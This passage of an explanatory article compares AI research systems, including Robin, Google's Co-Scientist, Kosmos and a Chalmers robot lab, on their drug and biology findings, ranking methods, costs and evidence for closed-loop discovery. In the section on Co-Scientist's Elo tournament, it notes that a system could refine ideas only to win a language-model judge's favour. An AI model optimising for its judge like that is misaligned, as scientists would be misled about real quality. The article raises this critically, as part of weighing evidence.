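A system like Robin could also help in a way that Amdahl's law leaves out. If it chose better experiments, scientists would need fewer of them, and the slow parts of research would take less time too. Avoiding one failed trial would save far more time than avoiding five months of reading. Whether Robin chooses better experiments is the most important disagreement about speed, and the Robin study can't resolve it because the researchers did not compare Robin's choices with those of specialists in the same test. If the candidates are no better than usual, producing them faster mainly leaves more of them waiting to be tested in the laboratory.

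Blekhman cites Capable, a San Francisco start-up, as an example of a company that has dealt with the problem. Capable announced that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the six parts of its platform. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept vets on standby.

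### What should people keep doing?

*Nature* published the two papers with an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Outside scientists mostly agree that people are needed, but they have different jobs in mind.

The RMIT dean thinks people are needed to define the question, check whether the predictions make sense and decide which to pursue. The dean also doubts that language alone is enough for science, because it can be vague where an experiment has to be exact, and expects more from models that connect text with structured data such as protein structures and cell images. Robin's outlines partly support the point about vagueness, since a person still had to turn them into volumes, doses and times.

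Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote the commentary that accompanied the papers. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Elemento welcomed the move towards AI at every step of discovery, but noted that the successful hypotheses mostly recombined known facts. Elemento considers it an open question whether such systems can go beyond this. Robin's developers would probably accept the description, since ITIF reports that they call its approach "combinatorial synthesis" and present it as a strength. Much useful human research is also recombination, so AI's reliance on it is a weak reason for leaving hypotheses to people.

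Checking is a stronger candidate. Konrad Kording told Tran that removing people from research altogether is "a big dream", and stressed the need for human oversight and validation. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes what can go wrong even when robots run the experiments. A 2023 *Nature* paper reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Robin's 7.5-fold figure is a smaller example of the same problem.

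More automation would increase the amount of checking needed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. ITIF wants governments to pay for automated laboratories so that systems like Robin can run experiments as well as propose them. Blekhman would prefer faster grants, approvals and peer review. The two proposals are compatible, but automated laboratories would not shorten a year's wait for a grant decision.

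FutureHouse's founders agree that people are still necessary. White emphasised to Tran that human scientists had done the experiments and the writing. Rodriques told Freethink that current AI is much better suited to hypotheses, literature searches and data analysis than to laboratory work, and that nobody can claim to do biology without testing ideas in the lab. He was optimistic, though, that robotics could close the gap within five years. In a note on the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb said the aim was to let scientists use automated workflows to work at a scale they couldn't manage alone. A scientist with a hundred proposals to consider instead of five will have less time to examine each one, unless checking also becomes faster.

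## How does Robin compare with other AI research systems?

*Nature* published papers on Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist on the same day. Both systems read the literature and rank hypotheses, but only Robin analyses the resulting laboratory data. Kosmos, Robin's successor, analyses far more data than Robin but needs an existing dataset. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connects language models to a laboratory robot, so it does bench work as well.

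| | Who sets the question | How the system develops and selects ideas | Who analyses the data | Who does the bench work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | a person names a disease | a language model compares fixed lists | Finch, with expert prompts | people |
| Co-Scientist | a scientist writes a research goal | a tournament in which new versions keep entering | people | people |
| Kosmos | a scientist writes a goal and supplies data | a shared record of findings suggests the next tasks | Kosmos | nobody, as the data already exist |
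| Chalmers system | people choose yeast, the system picks questions within it | language models and automated reasoning | the system | a robot |

### How Co-Scientist works

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Google first released a version of this work in February 2025, three months before Robin. Co-Scientist users write a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Robin needs only the name of a disease, so Co-Scientist users have more control over the question but more work to do at the start. They can also criticise ideas or add their own during the run.

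A supervising program divides the work among six agents. The Generation agent searches the web and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. The Reflection agent reviews them, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions to check each one. The Ranking agent runs the tournament, and the Proximity agent groups similar ideas so that they can be matched against each other. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

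Robin ranks a closed list once, after all the reports are finished. Co-Scientist's list keeps growing, so it uses Elo ratings, which change after every match. A new hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and meets B with rating $R_B$, its expected score and new rating are

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},\qquad R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. A newcomer at 1200 has a 24% chance of beating an idea rated 1400. If it wins, it gains about 24 points with $K=32$, a common value in chess. The expected score is the same as in Robin's formula if each strength is $10^{R/400}$, so the two systems differ less in the mathematics than in what they do with the result. Co-Scientist uses the winners as material for the next ideas.

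Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran for longer. But a language model decides which hypothesis wins each match, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on an independent ground truth. Revising an idea over many rounds could therefore improve the science or only make the idea more likely to be picked by the model. Robin is less exposed to this risk because it doesn't rewrite its candidates after seeing which ones won.

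The evidence from human experts was weaker. They ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. With only 11 goals, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

When the Reflection agent reviewed ideas that were already in print, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. This kind of check would have helped Robin, which doesn't have one. That may be why its lists for other diseases include drugs that doctors already prescribe for them.

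### What Co-Scientist found

For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists chose to test five of Co-Scientist's thirty highest-ranked drug proposals. Three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in culture. The most potent was binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, which halved growth in some cell lines at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar. An earlier trial had tested it in leukaemia and found that it did little on its own for patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease.

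The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins. Like Y-27632, KIRA6 is a research chemical, not a medicine.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed to halve growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
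| TK6 (comparison cells without leukaemia) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells, which suggests that a dose of KIRA6 could kill the cancer and spare other cells. But the other leukaemia lines, HL-60 and MOLM-13, needed about five and ten times as much drug as the comparison cells, respectively, so in a patient with cells like those, KIRA6 might harm healthy cells first.

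Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the researchers tested seven of them in two leukaemia cell lines. Two combinations were clearly synergistic in both lines, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict.

For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses about proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells, without poisoning the cells. One was the cancer drug vorinostat, which is also on FutureHouse's list of compounds for the retinal experiments.

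A third test involved no drug. Researchers had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species. When they gave Co-Scientist the topic, its top hypothesis after two days matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. This test is useful because the right answer existed and the system couldn't look it up. But the problem was easier than most, since the researchers already knew which question had an interesting answer.

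In the Co-Scientist studies, people interpreted all the laboratory results. Gottweis and colleagues plan to add data analysis and a connection to automated laboratories in later versions. Co-Scientist can take a scientist's written feedback into account, but it has no equivalent of Finch to analyse a flow cytometer's files. For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing candidates at the end, not counting time spent on the experiments and analysis.

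### Why the two studies don't show which system is better

Three of five drugs worked in Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, while Robin had one clear success among five or ten in its first round. This doesn't mean that Co-Scientist picks drugs better, because oncologists chose its five candidates from a list of thirty, whereas FutureHouse took Robin's top five in order. The tests also differed in difficulty, since many drugs kill cultured cells at a high enough dose, but few are likely to make retinal cells swallow more beads, as Robin's test required.

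Neither team compared its system's drugs with drugs that specialists chose without AI or with drugs picked at random, so neither success rate has a baseline. A fair comparison would use the same disease, test and number of drugs for both systems, without telling the laboratory which system had proposed each drug.

Google's team tested its single drugs at a range of doses, with three independent repeats, so its potency figures are more informative than Robin's single-dose results. FutureHouse's study is stronger in that it continued through a second round of proposals. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a framework for matching claims to evidence, would allow the same modest conclusion about both systems from cell tests like these, that the system, with experts guiding the work, generated candidates that received support in cultured cells.

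### Choosing experiments as well as ideas

Robin and Co-Scientist both rely on a language model's opinion to decide which ideas deserve a test. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, contrasts them with a system that uses a language model only to suggest explanations. Ordinary statistics then weigh each explanation by how well it fits the data, and the system picks the experiment that should settle the most uncertainty. The expected gain in information from an experiment is

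$$I=H(M)-\sum_r P(r)\,H(M\mid r)$$

where $H(M)$ measures the uncertainty about which explanation $M$ is right, and $r$ runs over the possible results.

*ABCA1*, the gene that became more active in Robin's RNA experiment, is a simple example. Suppose three explanations are equally likely: the pump the gene encodes increases uptake, uptake increases the pump, or the drug raises both separately. The uncertainty is then $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Silencing the gene before adding the drug would abolish the extra uptake only under the first explanation. That result has a one-in-three chance and would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise, two equally likely explanations would remain, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore $1.58-\tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 0.92 bits. Repeating the original sequencing would gain nothing, because the expected result is the same under all three explanations.

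Murphy's system predicted the results of new experiments better than several alternatives, but those experiments were simulations based on equations for enzymes, blood glucose and nerve cells. Nobody has such equations for an ageing retina, so the system's probabilities there would be partly guesswork. Murphy suggests that a system like Robin could use this method where the mechanism can be modelled precisely.

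### Kosmos and Edison Scientific

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, FutureHouse's commercial spinout, so the published figures on Kosmos's performance come from the company that sells it. When Rodriques and White announced the company, they said that building a product and supporting customers was a poor use of charitable money. Some of FutureHouse's staff moved to Edison, which also took over the platform that hosts Crow and Falcon. Rodriques and White were to run both organisations for the time being, with controls to manage conflicts of interest. In a June press release, Edison Scientific (2026) put its backing at $70 million, from Spark Capital, Triatomic Capital and other investors.

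Robin passes text from one step to the next, so each agent receives only a small part of what the others have found. Kosmos keeps a "world model", a structured record of findings that all its agents share. In each cycle, it launches up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel, adds summaries of the results to the record, and uses the record to decide what to do next. A run can last 12 hours. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code per run, almost ten times as much code as Robin wrote. It then writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the notebook with the relevant analysis.

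In the technical report *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check the accuracy of 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements overall. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data and confirm 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. These percentages are consistent with 11 correct interpretations out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 36% and 77%. Scientists would most want to act on the interpretations, so the overall figure makes the reports look safer to rely on than they are.

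In one demonstration, Kosmos analysed data on the brain chemistry of mice that researchers had cooled, and reached the same main conclusion as the researchers' unpublished analysis. In another, it found that certain brain cells in old mice make less flippase, a protein that keeps phosphatidylserine on the inside of the cell's membrane. Phosphatidylserine on the outside is the signal that makes RPE cells swallow shed outer segments, and Kosmos proposed that it might also make the brain's immune cells destroy ageing neurons. Data from people with Alzheimer's disease showed a similar fall in flippase. That supports the first part of the idea, but only an experiment could show that the immune cells act on the signal. In November 2025 Edison was still working to validate the idea in the laboratory.

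In announcing Kosmos, Rodriques and Hinks warn that it often "goes down rabbit holes", chasing results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs make this more likely. They often run it several times on the same question. So Kosmos is less limited by memory than Robin, but someone still has to pick out the findings worth testing.

### When a robot does the experiments

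The Chalmers researchers gave their system data on the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. According to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the system identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its understanding. It uses Eve, a robot that Ross King originally developed for drug discovery and that the team has updated with language models. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) describes the system as both designing and running its own experiments.

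Wik's article reports new discoveries about yeast but doesn't name them, so it shows that the loop can run, but not how valuable the results are. Yeast is also convenient because it grows quickly in liquid, whereas Robin's retinal cells had to sit for a week before each test. King and Ievgeniia Tiukova, another of the researchers, expect such systems to take over routine cycles of testing for now, while people set priorities, interpret the wider meaning and oversee the ethics.

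*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) shows more clearly what a larger number of tests makes possible. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a chosen target. The usual way to find them is to start with at least ten trillion random strands and keep those that bind. In this project, agents designed about 1,000 strands per round and received a measurement for each, including the failures. When tests against several targets showed that many strands stuck to all of them, the agents traced the problem to recurring patterns in the DNA and switched to other structures.

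Robin's second round had ten drugs, about a hundredth as many. A system can learn from ten results that one class of drug seems to work, but from a thousand it can also learn what the failures have in common. Working at that larger scale requires molecules that a laboratory can make and measure in bulk, and even then the project identifies laboratory testing as the main bottleneck.

Handing the bench work to robots also removes a person who might notice a problem. The scientists on the Robin project overrode some of its suggestions, for better or worse. A robot would carry out a badly designed experiment exactly as written, and can only do the kinds of experiment that its equipment allows. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, a review, notes that even in systems that use robots, people prepare the data and decide what counts as a satisfactory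 explanation.

### What better models change

Robin's models date from early 2025, and some of its structure exists to make up for their weaknesses. Much of that structure may no longer be necessary, like the restrictions on literature search that FutureHouse's developers dropped in PaperQA3. In Google's own tests, two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were each competitive with Co-Scientist on their own and used much less computing time. It is therefore unclear whether Robin's thirty Falcon reports and 300 comparisons still produce a better list than one strong model with a search tool. Testing both lists in the same laboratory would answer this, but there seems to be no such published comparison for Robin.

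The best evidence for a real change comes from a study of learning from experiments. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose genes to alter, see the results, and choose again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33% to 45% of the genes the agents named did not exist, and feedback improved the outcome by 0.8 on the study's measure, which could have been due to chance. With Sonnet 4.6, 3% to 9% of the named genes did not exist, and the best way of using feedback improved the outcome by 11.0.

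Robin's models are older than both, so this raises some doubt about how much they could learn from the first round of drugs. But the tasks differ, because choosing among thousands of genes requires finding a pattern in many results, while Robin mainly had to notice that a ROCK inhibitor had worked and suggest another.

Stronger models don't speed up cell growth or provide access to unpublished results. Gottweis and colleagues note that their system misses papers behind paywalls and most negative results, so a better model with the same literature will still tend to propose drugs that have failed in unpublished experiments. Expert instructions also remain useful, since written procedures nearly doubled the accuracy of a 2026 data-analysis system.

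### Can other people run Robin?

Anyone can download Robin's code, and Finch is now under the same free licence as the rest, but running Robin means paying several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for the models that write and judge the proposals, and the literature agents run on the platform that Edison took over. Once the companies withdraw the old models, users can substitute newer ones but won't be able to repeat the 2025 work exactly.

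Ghareeb and colleagues give no running cost in the preprint, but a rough estimate is possible for the judge. In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet read and $15 per million that it wrote. If each drug report is 5,000 tokens long and each verdict 1,000, then 300 comparisons cost

$$300\times\left(\frac{10{,}000\times 3+1{,}000\times 15}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)\approx \$13.50$$

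Data analysis may cost more. The agents in the BixBench3 tests cost $43 per attempt, so ten runs would cost $430, although those analyses started from much larger files than Robin's. Kosmos launched at $200 per run, which Rodriques and Hinks called heavily discounted, with some free use for academics. For a laboratory that has to buy cells, drugs and sequencing, access to the equipment and to people who can check the output probably matters more than any of these prices.

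There is little sign so far that other groups have used all of Robin. Murphy, for instance, compared Robin with other systems by its design. Outside scientists have been more involved with Kosmos. Academic groups supplied the questions for its early runs, but Edison's staff ran it for them because it had no user interface yet.

### How good is the evidence for closed loops?

*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found only nine systems that complete the whole loop from idea to result and back. In seven of them, a computer program checks the answer, which is possible for tasks like writing code. The eighth is supported only by its developers' own claims. The ninth is CAMEO, a 2020 system for finding new materials that predates today's language models. It is the only one whose loop has outside validation from physical experiments.

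The survey also describes a danger in letting a system build on its own results. If the checks miss a false finding even once, it enters the system's stored knowledge, and later rounds treat it as established. This could have happened with Robin's 7.5-fold figure for ripasudil, which was probably far too large. If the researchers had continued to a third round, Robin would have based its proposals on that figure.

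Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accept that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but call the full loop "still often anecdotal". They contrast biology with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly and at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that pass. In biology, each test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question.

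A rough calculation shows how far a study like Robin's is from firmer evidence. Suppose that 10% of the drugs in a second round work when the system hasn't seen the first round's results, and 20% work when it has. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.1\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.8)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}\approx 196$$

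drugs in each group. At ten drugs per round, that is about 20 rounds with feedback and 20 without. The aptamer project tests enough designs to make such a comparison in a single round.

Zitnik and colleagues want AI systems that can follow a line of research for days to months and learn from results that are few, late and unreliable. They propose checking hypotheses with computational tools first, and then in laboratories and clinics. Scientists would choose which experiments to run, while the AI would keep reviewing its hypotheses as results accumulate and record which hypothesis each result tested. For Robin, this record would cover all 21 compounds on the preprint's list, with the reason for trying each one, its rank, and how the cells responded.
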